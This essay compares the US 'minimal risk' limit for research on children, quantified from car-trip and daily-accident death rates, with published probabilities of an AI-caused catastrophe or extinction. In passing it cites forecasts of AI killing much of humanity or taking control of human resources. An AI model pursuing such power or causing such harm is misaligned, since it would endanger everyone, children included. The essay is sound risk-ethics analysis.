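# Minimal-risk limits for children compared with published estimates of AI catastrophe

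## What minimal risk and AI catastrophe estimates measure

Under research ethics, an adult who understands a study can agree to run some risk in it to help future patients. A young child can't, so US rules let a parent enrol a child in a study that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is very small. The main limit is called minimal risk, which means risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests.

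Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have estimated the probability of a much larger harm, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. Such an event would kill children as well as adults. If a guardian may accept only a limited risk to a child for the good of others, does the estimated risk from AI exceed that limit?

The US rule does not bind AI developers. It covers research that federal agencies fund, conduct or regulate, and research at institutions that have chosen to extend it to all their work. It is worth borrowing because the moral problem it addresses extends beyond medicine. *Does benefit justify research with children?* (Binik, 2017) treats research on children as one case of imposing risk on people who have not consented, alongside storing radioactive waste and regulating transport safety. A moral theory that only adds up costs and benefits can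 allow grave risks to a few children for the sake of many others. A theory built on rights and consent would forbid nearly everything if applied strictly, because nearly every action carries some tiny chance of seriously harming somebody. The paediatric rule is a practical compromise between the two, and review boards (the committees that must approve studies on human subjects) apply it routinely.

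### What a parent can and cannot agree to

Voluntary informed consent justifies research with adults because they have autonomy, meaning authority over their own lives. A parent has no such authority over a child's life. Spriggs (2023) explains in *Children and bioethics* that researchers owe parents the same disclosure they would owe an adult volunteer, but that a parent's agreement is still not "real consent". It serves the child's welfare and acts as a check on the researcher. The regulations therefore use the term "parental permission".

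That difference explains the cap. A review board must also approve adult studies, and it considers whether the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. But the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) notes that the federal rules don't set narrow risk categories for adults as they do for children. The rules are based on the assumption that adults can decide for themselves whether to accept more than minimal risk with nothing to gain. A parent who made that decision for a child would be risking someone else's safety.

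Children who are old enough also give or withhold assent. Assent is an affirmative agreement to take part, so failing to object doesn't count. Spriggs says that assent shows respect for the child and that the protection comes from the parent.

The theologian Paul Ramsey, whom Binik discusses, thought even this limit too permissive and held that no one may use a child in research unrelated to the child's own treatment. The Institute of Medicine committee replied on practical grounds that hardly any research is entirely free of risk, and that a "no risk" standard would block much of the work that improves children's health.

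### The categories of permitted research

The US regulations protecting children in research date from 1983. Duenas, Wilfond and Johnson note in *Clearing Muddy Waters* that they went more than 35 years without substantive revision. The regulations sort research into four categories, set out in consecutive sections of Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Section | Risk and benefit to the child | Main further conditions |
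| --- | --- | --- |
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Parental permission; the child's assent where appropriate |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit must justify the risk |
| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit | Vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition; experiences comparable to those the child already faces |
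| 46.407 | Research that fits none of the other categories | Approval by the US health secretary; a reasonable opportunity to address a serious problem in children's health or welfare |

Two of these sections of the Code of Federal Regulations matter most for a child who gains nothing from the research. *Research not involving greater than minimal risk* is the ordinary route, and Stanford University asks its researchers to get one parent's permission for it. *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, which covers a minor increase over minimal risk, is harder to satisfy. The procedure must be reasonably similar to what the child already goes through in medical, dental, social or educational settings, and the knowledge must be of "vital importance" for understanding or relieving the child's own disorder or condition. Stanford asks for two parents' permission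 for this research.

A healthy child in a control group has no disorder or condition, so the limit for that child is minimal risk. An AI catastrophe would threaten all children, most of them healthy. On a strict reading, AI should therefore be compared with the minimal-risk standard. Using a minor increase over minimal risk instead is a concession to anyone who finds that standard too severe.

Section 46.407 sets no fixed level of risk, so a cabinet secretary can lift the limit for a sufficiently important study. Someone who thinks AI will cure childhood diseases might appeal to this section, or argue that AI belongs under 46.405 because today's children could benefit themselves. Under 46.405, though, the question is whether the benefit to the child justifies the risk, and a cap designed for children with nothing to gain does not settle that.

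### A definition without a number

The federal definition calls a risk minimal when the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" do not exceed "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine examinations and tests. It gives no number and does not list the activities that count as daily life, which is much more dangerous for some children than for others. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman, whom the Institute of Medicine quotes, complained that this part of the definition may explain "the obscure" with "the more obscure". The minor increase over minimal risk is even vaguer, because the regulations leave it undefined and the Institute of Medicine offered only descriptions such as "just a bit more" than minimal.

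Review boards disagree about what counts as minimal risk when the limit has no number. In a survey of board chairs that the Institute of Medicine describes, 81 per cent judged a single blood draw to be minimal risk. Only 15 per cent said the same of one draw a week for six weeks, and 32 per cent thought that schedule exceeded even a minor increase over minimal risk. The chairs were rating short descriptions and might have agreed more about real protocols. But the drop came entirely from repetition, which suggests that a risk most chairs accept once may be too much when repeated, so any limit needs to specify the period it covers.

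The definition also does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. Under the relative interpretation, a board would use the daily lives of the children in the study, so children from dangerous neighbourhoods could face more dangerous research. The Institute of Medicine rejected this interpretation as unjust and based the standard on average, healthy, normal children. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) specified that these children must also live in safe environments. If the relative interpretation were applied to AI, a technology that made every child's life more dangerous would also raise the limit on the risk it was allowed to pose.

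### Chances in a million

Risk, in this setting, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the Institute of Medicine adds its duration. No review board would treat a one-in-ten chance of a bruise like a one-in-ten chance of death. Comparing an AI catastrophe with minimal risk is simplest when both are measured by the same harm, and death is the obvious choice because most published AI figures concern deaths.

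Probabilities of death in ordinary life are so small that percentages become awkward. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, recommend counting in chances per million, and call one chance in a million a micromort. Their everyday example uses deaths in England and Wales from accidents, murder, suicide and other external causes, which came to about 18,000 in 2008 in a population of 54 million:

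18,000 ÷ (54,000,000 × 365) ≈ 0.9 per million per day

An average person's risk from such causes was roughly one per million each day, or about 333 per million over a year. This average covers all ages, so it is not a child's figure. A risk of "one per million" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a day, a year or an event, and Spiegelhalter and Pearson insist on stating the unit of exposure. The risk from a general anaesthetic, about 10 per million, is naturally stated per operation.

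Figures for AI usually come as percentages, and the conversion can be startling. One per cent is 10,000 per million.

### What a probability of AI catastrophe is

The anaesthetic figure is based on deaths counted over a large number of operations. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, because none has happened. An expert's probability of 5 per cent is a measure of how strongly that person expects a catastrophe, given what they know and how they weigh the arguments. Spiegelhalter and Pearson prefer to read all such odds as judgements on the available information, which would include the anaesthetic figure. The two kinds of number can therefore share a scale, though the anaesthetic figure has far more evidence to support it.

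Estimates of AI catastrophe can vary widely with their starting assumptions, even when one author uses one general approach. Freitas Groff (2023) looked at how often things went badly in different reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might resemble the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Depending on which classes were included and how they were combined, the estimated probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, or from 100 to about 167,000 per million.

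The same exercise gave probabilities of 5 to 60 per cent for a different outcome, in which AI comes to control the resources that humans control now. A person could survive that outcome, so every estimate needs its definition of the harm stated beside it. Many forecasters define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Others estimate the chance of extinction, and some surveys combine extinction with a permanent loss of human control that need not kill anyone. Every estimate also needs the period it covers, because a 5 per cent chance by 2030 implies a much higher average yearly risk to a child than a 5 per cent chance by 2100.

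Minimal risk is also a limit on individual risk, while catastrophe probabilities concern societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper on AI risk thresholds, defines individual risk as the yearly probability that a single person dies and societal risk as the probability of an event with many deaths. If everyone on Earth separately ran a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 people would almost certainly die. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance that everyone died together, each child's risk would be the same. A comparison based on minimal risk treats these two cases as equal, though many people would consider the second worse.

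### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have described AI as an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* makes this criticism of products already in use, such as biometric payment systems tested in refugee camps. Philosophers of technology have proposed judging any new technology by the principles that govern research on human subjects. Neither group sets a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe.

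Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, comes closest. He begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing the whole family in the car. He then asks what probability of extinction would be acceptable for a new AI model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called this probability a person's "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2 per cent, or 20,000 per million. Häggström declines to name a figure, but warns against applying one to each release separately, because 35 releases at 2 per cent each would leave humanity with slightly less than an even chance of survival.

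Häggström also doubts that medical informed consent can be extended to a whole society. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and without a veto the word "consent" is misleading. This objection has less force against the paediatric limit, which exists because children cannot give consent. It still has some force, because the limit normally applies alongside parental permission, and parents who can refuse to enrol a child in a study cannot opt a child out of AI development.

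In pre-trial testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, put the extinction risk that humanity would accept at closer to 1 in 100 million per year, using the background danger from asteroids as a benchmark. Koch reports that Russell contrasted this with the roughly one in ten that some AI chief executives acknowledge. The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is a yearly rate and the second has no stated period. If a 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over fifty years, it is about 2,100 per million a year, and the factor drops to around 210,000, which is still vast but about fifty times smaller.

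Other benchmarks come from industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK nuclear regulator, for which a risk of death is unacceptable above 100 per million per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one per million. Regulators wrote those limits for populations that include adults, who at least have a vote. A search for anyone who had set the paediatric research limit beside a probability of AI catastrophe found none, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures. It takes four steps:

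1. Choose a ceiling, the highest probability of death that a given reading of minimal risk allows, and note its unit of exposure.
2. Choose an estimate of AI catastrophe, and note who made it, what harm it covers and by what date.
3. Convert both to the risk that one child bears over one period. For the AI estimate this means multiplying by the share killed, the fraction of people who would die if the catastrophe happened, and adjusting for the time horizon.
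4. Compare the results, and judge how much confidence the AI figure deserves.

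## Putting a number on minimal risk

The regulations don't put a number on the minimal-risk limit. When bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked 188 chairs of review boards to classify the risks of research on children, 48 per cent classed an MRI scan as minimal risk and 44 per cent classed it as something higher. Wendler and Grady suggest in *Ethical Issues in Research with Vulnerable Populations* that the chairs disagreed because nobody had gathered systematic data on the risks of a child's ordinary day. Without such data, the chairs may have relied on intuition, which psychologists have found to be an unreliable guide to risk.

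The NIH bioethicist David Wendler set out to collect the missing data. He and his colleagues, including Belsky and Thompson, published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2005 as *Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard*.

### The dangers of an ordinary day

The rule, as the Institute of Medicine interprets it, refers to average, healthy children, so the team looked at what such children do all day. Weiss (2005), in *Medical Studies and the Average American Kid*, mentions car rides, playgrounds, sporting events, bathing and swimming. Some statistics came from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and some from sports organisations, but many came from individual researchers who had spent years counting injuries in obscure activities.

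The federal definition also mentions routine tests, and data on those were harder to find. For the glucose tolerance test, which doctors use to check for diabetes, the team found, after many failed attempts, a doctor who had tracked injuries across 14,000 tests but never published the work. For psychological harm, they found a researcher with data on stress in 6,000 children.

The team used these data to estimate the chance of harm in a single instance of an activity, such as one car trip or one game. The definition allows any risk no greater than those ordinarily encountered, so the most dangerous activity that counts as ordinary sets the limit. Car travel had the highest risk of death, and sport had the highest risk of injury.

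For children aged 14 and under, Wendler's team put the risk of death at 0.06 per million for an average car trip and 0.6 per million for a riskier but still ordinary trip. For ages 15 to 19, the figures were 0.4 and 4 per million. Many people of that age drive themselves or ride with friends who have only just learned, which probably explains much of the difference between the age groups.

The paper therefore yields four possible ceilings for the risk of death under a single definition, and the highest is 67 times the lowest. For a healthy eight-year-old, the ceiling would be either 0.06 or 0.6. The wording of the rule gives some support to the higher figure, since ordinary families make some trips that are more dangerous than average. A board that wanted to be strict would use the lower figure, which is the average.

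The team's figure for lasting harm comes from basketball, which causes 58 permanent disabilities per million instances of play. That is nearly a thousand times the risk of death on a young child's average car trip. In daily life, children are far more likely to be injured than killed, so a limit set for one risk can't be used for the other.

The number limits only the part of a research risk that is not offset by a benefit to the child. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, calls this part the net risk. A board first sets aside any treatment the child would receive anyway. It then weighs each research procedure against the child's alternatives, including doing nothing. Wendler's example is a malaria trial in which children give a little extra blood for research. Giving the extra blood doesn't benefit them, so all of its risk is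 net risk, and the board compares it with the risks of daily life for average healthy children. The board may not reason that blood draws are normal for these children because they are ill.

### Child car deaths in 2024

The data behind the 2005 paper are now more than twenty years old. The most recent US counts are in NHTSA's *Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2024, 677 children aged 14 and under died as occupants of cars and light trucks, in a population of 59.7 million children:

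677 ÷ 59,700,000 ≈ 11.3 per million per year

Adding pedestrians, cyclists and all other road deaths brings the total to 1,032 children, or 17.3 per million per year.

A figure per trip also requires the number of trips. FHWA's *Mobility Trends Population Demographics Brief*, from the Federal Highway Administration, gives an average of 2.1 trips per person per day in 2022:

11.3 ÷ (2.1 × 365) ≈ 0.015 per million per trip

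That average covers all ages. Children don't commute to work, and FHWA's *Drivers of Demand* (2025) gives a lower average of 1.71 trips a day for people without jobs, which raises the risk to about 0.018 per million per trip. Both results are rough because FHWA counts trips of every kind, including walks. People take fewer car trips than these averages, so the risk of each car trip is somewhat higher.

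The new result is about a quarter of the 0.06 per million that Wendler's team published, mostly because Wendler's team very likely used a narrower count of trips. Car travel has probably not become four times safer for children. At FHWA's 2001 average of 4.1 trips a day, 0.06 per million per trip adds up to about 90 per million per year, or more than 5,000 deaths a year among 60 million children. NHTSA counted 1,144 child traffic deaths of all kinds in 2015. Roads were more dangerous for children in 2001, but hardly by that much. The yearly figure avoids this problem because it is calculated from only deaths and population.

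Older teenagers face a much higher risk. NHTSA counted 2,418 deaths among vehicle occupants aged 15 to 20. If each year of age contains about 4 million people, as it does among younger children, their risk is roughly 100 per million per year, or 0.13 to 0.16 per million per trip, again less than half the 2005 figure of 0.4. Rates that combine children with teenagers can therefore mislead. Safe Kids (2025), a child-safety organisation, reports 3,302 deaths among vehicle occupants aged 0 to 19 in 2023, a rate of 39.6 per million. Using that rate for young children would set the ceiling more than three times too high.

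Unlike the 2005 work, Weiss gives total risks for one day. Weiss says that on an average day, a child's risk of an injury that needs hospital treatment can be as high as 1 in 250, and the risk of accidental death at ages 15 to 19 can be as high as 1 in 100,000 (10 per million). These must be upper bounds. A child who ran a 1-in-250 risk every day would go to hospital with an injury about three times every two years. A daily death risk of 10 per million would kill about 3,650 of every million teenagers each year, more than thirty times the rate from car travel. The death figure can serve as a ceiling for a single dangerous day, but multiplying it by 365 gives a yearly risk that no group of ordinary teenagers bears.

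The risk of a car trip also varies widely, so a "riskier but still ordinary" trip can have ten times the average risk. According to NHTSA, 32 per cent of the children known to be unrestrained in fatal crashes in 2024 died, compared with 10 per cent of those in a seat belt or child seat. An estimated 221 of the 1,032 children killed on the roads that year died in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and 117 of those 221 were the impaired driver's passengers.

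The HHS advisory committee ties the standard to children in safe environments but does not define a safe environment, so it is unclear whether such trips count towards the ceiling. If a safe environment includes wearing a seat belt, the yearly figure falls. Of the children killed in cars and light trucks whose restraint use NHTSA knew, 61 per cent were restrained. Applying that share to all 677 deaths gives about 412, or 7 per million per year. This slightly understates the risk to restrained children because it divides by all children, including those who ride without a belt.

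A limit based on traffic deaths also changes as road safety changes. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), deaths of child pedestrians and child cyclists have each fallen by 92 per cent since 1975. A board that based its limit on those deaths would have allowed far more risk in 1975 than now. The yearly rate for all child traffic deaths has been steadier recently, staying between 17.1 and 20.4 per million from 2015 to 2024.

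### Matching harms by severity

Car trips and basketball provide limits for death and disability, but medical procedures cause many harms that don't occur in daily life. Wendler and Grady mention intubation, in which a doctor passes a tube into the windpipe and may scrape it. Children face essentially no risk of a scraped windpipe in daily life, so a board that compared each harm only with the same harm in daily life would have to reject the procedure, however trivial the scrape.

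*Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, JAMA, 2010) describes a method that avoids this problem. A committee lists the harms a procedure could cause and rates each one on a severity scale. It then estimates how likely each harm is and compares that with the likelihood of an equally severe harm in an activity people already accept. The procedure passes if every harm is about as likely as its counterpart or less likely.

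The scale has seven levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Rid and colleagues expanded it from five levels and changed the examples after consulting focus groups and 43 international experts. They assigned harms to levels based on factors such as pain, duration, the burden of treatment, and how far a person could adapt and still pursue important goals. Death and severe dementia are both classed as catastrophic.

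They tested the method on two procedures, using driving and sport as the main comparators. One was an allergy skin test, in which a nurse pricks the skin with small amounts of allergen. The other was a liver biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle through the skin. Their figures convert to chances per million as follows, with one of the biopsy's harms at each level.

| Level of harm | Daily-life comparator | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
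| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | Bruise: about 1,000,000 | Brief pain: about 1,000,000 | Brief mild pain: about 1,000,000 |
| Small | Common cold, one day: 220,000 | Mild general reaction: 110 to 300 | Anxiety beforehand: 310,000 |
| Moderate | Fracture or dislocation, surfing contest: 700 | Moderate general reaction: 20 to 50 | Bleeding that needs a transfusion: 1,600 to 7,330 |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament, sports practice: 80 | Severe reaction with intubation: 20 to 50 | Bleeding that needs surgery or a similar procedure: 670 |
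| Major | Loss of a finger, workday in a service job: 0.08 | None | None |
| Severe | Paraplegia, day of skiing: 0.3 | None | None |
| Catastrophic | Death, riskier car trip: 2 | About 0 (one case report) | 0 to 400 |

The allergy test passes at every level, so it looks safer in the data than most of the surveyed board chairs assumed. Only 23 per cent of them had called it minimal risk, and 27 per cent had rated it as more than a minor increase over minimal risk. The biopsy fails at several levels.

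The comparator activities produce inconsistent limits. The method allows a higher probability of paraplegia than of losing a finger, although paraplegia is worse, because one figure comes from skiing and the other from service work. Several of the comparators also describe adults. The figure of 2 per million for death applies to adolescents and adults on a riskier trip, so it is too high for a young child, for whom Wendler's team gave 0.6 per million. The method makes a board's choice of comparators visible, but Rid and colleagues say it does not settle which activities are appropriate, so the board still has to defend its choice.

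The scale also helps interpret the basketball figure, since "permanent disability" covers a wide range of injuries. Rid and colleagues class a torn knee ligament with lasting instability as a significant harm, three levels below death, and estimate about 80 complete tears per million sports practices. Paraplegia from a day's skiing is more than two hundred times rarer. The basketball figure of 58 disabilities per million is close to the estimate for ligament tears, which suggests but does not prove that many of those disabilities were closer to a bad knee than to paralysis.

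Rid and colleagues plot no risk below 0.01 per million because they assume that a chance of less than one in 100 million is unlikely to affect anyone's moral judgement. Stuart Russell proposed the same one in 100 million as an acceptable risk of extinction, although his figure covers a year and theirs covers one procedure or activity. They also grade evidence as strong if it comes from more than 1,000 observations, and as weak if it comes from fewer than 100 or from expert opinion. An estimate of AI catastrophe would be graded weak. Rid and colleagues want boards to see the grade so that they can judge risks more strictly when data are scarce.

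### An MRI scan against a car trip

Schmidt, Marshall and colleagues later put numbers on the risks of MRI, the procedure that had divided the board chairs almost evenly. In *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard*, they asked whether a scan of a healthy child is minimal risk under the Canadian and US definitions. The scanner uses no X-rays, but its magnet can pull metal objects through the air and disturb implants, and its radio waves can burn skin.

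They took their counts from a US government database of accidents with medical devices. From 1995 to 2005 it recorded 389 MRI accidents, mostly burns, and nine deaths, against roughly 225 million scans:

9 ÷ 225,000,000 = 0.04 per million per scan

The comparison figures came from Wendler's team, which put the risk of an average car trip at 0.06 per million for children 14 and under and 0.4 per million for those aged 15 to 19. The estimated risk of the scan was lower than both.

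Reporting to the database is voluntary, and perhaps only 1 to 10 per cent of non-fatal injuries reach it. Schmidt and Marshall's team assumed the worst case, 1 per cent, and multiplied the injury count by 100, which gave about 170 injuries per million scans. A review of children's sport had found injury rates from 40 per million hours of football to 127,300 per million hours of ice hockey. A scan takes about an hour, so its estimated rate is near the bottom of that range.

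Schmidt and Marshall's team also compared fear of the scan with everyday fears. In a survey of patients aged 10 to 18, 12 per cent said the confined space disturbed them, 16 per cent said the noise did, and 1.2 per cent could not finish the scan because of claustrophobia. Parents of younger children reported everyday fears much more often, with about half naming the dark and about half naming spiders. The team concluded that a plain scan can meet the minimal-risk standard if staff screen the children and follow known safety procedures.

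Scans with an injected contrast agent did not qualify as minimal risk. The agent causes anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, in about 75 children per million doses. The closest comparison in a healthy child's life is vaccination, where the rate is about 0.65 per million. Sedation did not qualify either, because the team could find nothing in a healthy child's life to compare it with.

Nothing in a child's day resembles an AI catastrophe, so it would fail on the same ground before anyone estimated its probability. This outcome is likely under Canada's rule, which compares research risks with those in the parts of everyday life that relate to the research. AI risk fares better on the severity scale, which rates all deaths the same whatever their cause.

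The comparison of deaths is less certain than the conclusion suggests. With only nine deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.08 per million, a range that includes the 0.06 for a car trip. The team adjusted injuries for under-reporting but not deaths, so the recorded death rate may be too low. However, five of the nine deaths came from the failure of pacemakers or insulin pumps, which healthy children don't have, so healthy children's risk is probably well below 0.04 per million.

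With the newer car figure of 0.015 to 0.018 per million, the result reverses, and an MRI scan carries more than twice the risk of an average trip. The scan's risk is still far below the 0.6 per million for a riskier ordinary trip. Few people would call MRI unacceptable because someone had counted car trips differently. When two risks this small differ only by a factor of two or three, the difference is little reason to accept one and reject the other. The comparison is more useful for contrast agents, whose risk is more than a hundred times that of their comparator.

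### Standards without a probability

Not every definition of minimal risk can yield a number of this kind. The Council of Europe, as quoted by Wendler, counts research as minimal risk if it should result "at the most, in a very slight and temporary negative impact" on health. This definition limits the expected harm but gives no probability for a remote chance of death, and it leaves each committee to decide what is slight.

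Other guidelines rely on routine medical examinations alone. For healthy children, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends measuring height, weight and head circumference and testing sight and hearing. The only invasive test it endorses for every healthy child is a single heel prick at birth. Wendler concludes that this version of the standard would rule out nearly all research with any net risk. The risk of death it allows is close to zero, although Wendler does not give a figure.

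The "minor increase over minimal risk" has no published number either. Wendler and Emanuel proposed defining it as the level of risk faced by children whose lives are more dangerous than average in socially acceptable ways, such as children who work on family farms. Someone could calculate a ceiling from farm accident rates.

The public might accept a much higher risk. Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies* describes a survey in which about half of respondents supported research with a 1 per cent chance of death, or 10,000 per million, if it could lead to treatments that extended future patients' lives. The children in the example already had short life expectancies, so the figure does not apply to healthy children. Only a quarter of respondents said they would enrol their own child.

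Weiss reports that review boards routinely reject studies whose risks are well below those of a child's ordinary day. Numbers derived from daily life, such as the car figures, are therefore permissive compared with how boards have applied the rule. Whether daily life should be the standard at all is a separate moral question.

### Candidate ceilings

For a healthy child of 14 or under, the published ceiling on the risk of death is 0.06 per million on a strict reading and 0.6 per million on a generous one. Both figures are for a single trip. A year of car travel carries a risk of 11.3 per million, 189 times the strict figure, so the choice of unit alone can decide a comparison with AI. A yearly figure suits a hazard that persists all year more naturally, but it treats a year of driving as one permitted exposure. None of these sources sets a limit for a whole study. Wendler has boards assess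 each procedure separately but also consider the total amount of blood a child gives over the study.

| Harm | Chances per million | Age group | Unit of exposure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 0.015 to 0.018 | 14 and under | Average trip | Calculated from NHTSA and FHWA |
| Death | 0.06 | 14 and under | Average car trip | Wendler's team, 2005 |
| Death | 0.6 | 14 and under | Riskier ordinary car trip | Wendler's team, 2005 |
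| Death | 0.4 | 15 to 19 | Average car trip | Wendler's team, 2005 |
| Death | 4 | 15 to 19 | Riskier ordinary car trip | Wendler's team, 2005 |
| Death | 2 | Adolescents and adults | Riskier car trip | Rid and colleagues |
| Death | 10 | 15 to 19 | Day, upper bound for all accidents | Weiss |
| Death | 7 | 14 and under | Year of car travel, restrained | Calculated from NHTSA |
| Death | 11.3 | 14 and under | Year of car travel | Calculated from NHTSA |
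| Death | 17.3 | 14 and under | Year, all traffic | NHTSA |
| Permanent disability | 58 | Children | Instance of playing basketball | Wendler's team, 2005 |
| Paraplegia | 0.3 | All ages | Day of skiing | Rid and colleagues |

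## Whether the risks of daily life are the right ceiling

All the ceilings on the risk of death are based on car travel or everyday accidents. They show how much risk children run, but they don't justify adding a risk of the same size for somebody else's benefit. Bullying is common in schools, but that doesn't entitle an adult to bully a child. Parents also have a good reason to put a child in a car, such as getting the child to school or to the doctor. The minimal-risk standard limits the risk of procedures that do nothing for the child, so a risk that parents accept for the child's own sake looks like the wrong measure.

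### Why a common risk might be acceptable

One defence of the daily-life standard is that research risks replace daily ones. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, credits this argument to Benjamin Freedman and two colleagues, who published it in 1993. A child in a scanner isn't playing on a climbing frame, so if the scan is no more dangerous, the child's total risk does not rise. Binik accepts this for short procedures but notes that it fails when the risk outlasts the visit, as when a child takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling, running both risks at once.

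The replacement argument doesn't support AI developers. Training a model doesn't reduce the risks children already face, such as riding in cars, so any risk from AI adds to them.

The other defence is that daily risks are acceptable in themselves. Wendler rejected this in a 2010 book, which Binik quotes. People ignore the danger of driving to the shops because of how they think about familiar risks, and Wendler thinks this explains their attitude but doesn't justify it. In psychological studies, people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones and expect misfortune to happen to someone else.

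Binik grants the evidence but draws a different conclusion. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the grocery shop ask whether they need groceries, and few look up crash statistics. If they did and found they had underestimated the danger, most would still go. Binik infers that they accept the risk as reasonable for the sake of a life they value. We regard people who avoid every lift, bus and crowded street as having a disorder, and offer them therapy.

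I̶t is a plausible inference, though a weaker one than it looks.

Binik offers no survey to show that families would keep driving, and a family that had to drive to buy food would do so whatever it thought of the risk.

Binik gives two answers to the objection that car trips benefit the child. First, some daily activities don't benefit the child, such as riding along on a parent's work errand. Second, communities ask children to take small risks for shared goals. For example, a child who sorts the recycling may get cut, though most of the benefit goes to later generations.

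The errand matters more for the car figures because it is a car trip. Parents impose the risk of a drive on children who gain nothing from it, and few people object. That supports a ceiling measured per trip, whether 0.06 or 0.6 per million. It gives less support to the yearly figure of 11.3 per million, because much of a child's travel in a year benefits the child. On Binik's reasoning, only driving done for other people's sake should count, so the yearly ceiling should be lower. Binik also thinks the standard should refer to activities done in the accepted way, such as car travel with a seat belt, which favours the figure for restrained children, 7 per million, over 11.3.

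Binik's defence is less helpful to anyone who wants to apply the number elsewhere. Binik calls a purely quantitative limit at least somewhat arbitrary. Knowing that recycling carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a cut is not enough to decide whether a child should recycle, because the decision also depends on what recycling is worth. An AI developer could similarly argue that society values AI and should allow it more risk than a car trip. But Binik's argument relies on people still accepting a risk once they know its size, and Binik allows that evidence can make an activity unacceptable. The developer would have to show that people who knew the estimates of catastrophe would still accept the risk for their children.

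### Routine examinations, charity work and chores

The strictest alternative is to allow no risk. According to Wendler, German guidelines from 1931, perhaps the first systematic rules for research, prohibited any study of children that "in any way endangers the child". The Institute of Medicine's objection to a "no risk" standard applies to that rule.

*Eliminating the daily life risks standard from the definition of minimal risk* (Resnik, 2005) proposed a less drastic change: dropping daily life from the US definition and keeping only routine examinations or tests. The case for this is that the definition would be clearer, since paediatricians know what happens at a check-up but nobody can list everything a child does in a day.

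Binik argues that the risks of a check-up are no guide to what a child may bear for others, because a check-up benefits the child by catching problems early. The objection to car trips applies with more force to Resnik's standard, because hardly any part of a check-up resembles the work errand. Some countries also offer children no routine check-ups, so a board there would have nothing to compare a study's risks with. Resnik's standard allows almost no risk of death, so nearly any estimate of AI catastrophe would exceed its limit.

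Wendler prefers to compare research with charitable activities, in which children also help strangers. Children plant crops, dig wells and collect donations on Global Youth Service Day, and society encourages parents to let them. Binik finds this comparison too narrow because it leaves out valuable activities that aren't charity, such as attending another religion's ceremonies to promote tolerance. It also leaves out the youngest children, so a board that followed the charity standard literally could not approve research on infants. The housing charity Habitat for Humanity, for example, excludes children under five from its activities and allows nobody under 16 on a construction site.

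The philosopher Terrence Ackerman proposed that the ceiling should be the risks parents may properly expose a child to for the sake of moral education, such as those of washing the dishes or going along on a dull trip to the grocery shop. Binik objects that good parents disagree too much for this to yield a limit. James Mill, for example, taught his son John Stuart Greek at three and Latin at eight. John Stuart blamed this training for a severe depression at 20, but he also became one of the most influential philosophers of his century.

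These disagreements affect the theory more than the permitted risk of death. Children usually get to a charity event by car, and often go on dull trips to the grocery shop by car too. Wendler's and Ackerman's standards would therefore both allow roughly the risk of one ordinary drive, without relying on any benefit to the child. None of the alternatives gives a much higher ceiling, and only the check-up standard gives a much lower one.

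### Whose daily life counts

The rule has been ambiguous about whose daily life sets the standard since it was drafted. According to the National Academies' *Defining, Interpreting, and Applying Concepts of Risk and Benefit in Clinical Research*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2004 report, a national commission proposed in 1977 to use the daily lives "of healthy children". The government dropped those words from the definition it published in 1981. The preamble referred instead to the daily life of "the subjects of the research", but the rule itself did not include that phrase either.

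In the extreme case, the relative interpretation would let researchers expose a child in a war zone to enormous risks. The South African Department of Health (2014) avoids this by defining minimal risk by what people ordinarily encounter "in daily life in a stable society" or in routine tests. The HHS advisory committee, SACHRP, took a similar view in 2005. Under its *Appendix B*, a board reviewing a study abroad should use the American idea of a safe environment, however dangerous the local children's lives are.

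Even healthy children in stable countries can have bad lives, for instance if someone abuses them. Binik, in *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, therefore proposed basing the limit on the daily risks of children who are "not unduly burdened by their daily lives". These children fare well, with good health, close relationships, time to play and several other goods.

AI poses a harder version of the war-zone problem. Suppose it exposed every child to a yearly risk of death of 100 per million, about nine times the risk from car travel. If that risk counted as part of daily life, the ceiling would rise to at least 100 per million a year. AI would then fall within the ceiling even if its risk were 1,000 or 10,000 per million, because that risk would be compared with itself. A drug company could also cite the higher ceiling to justify a more dangerous trial.

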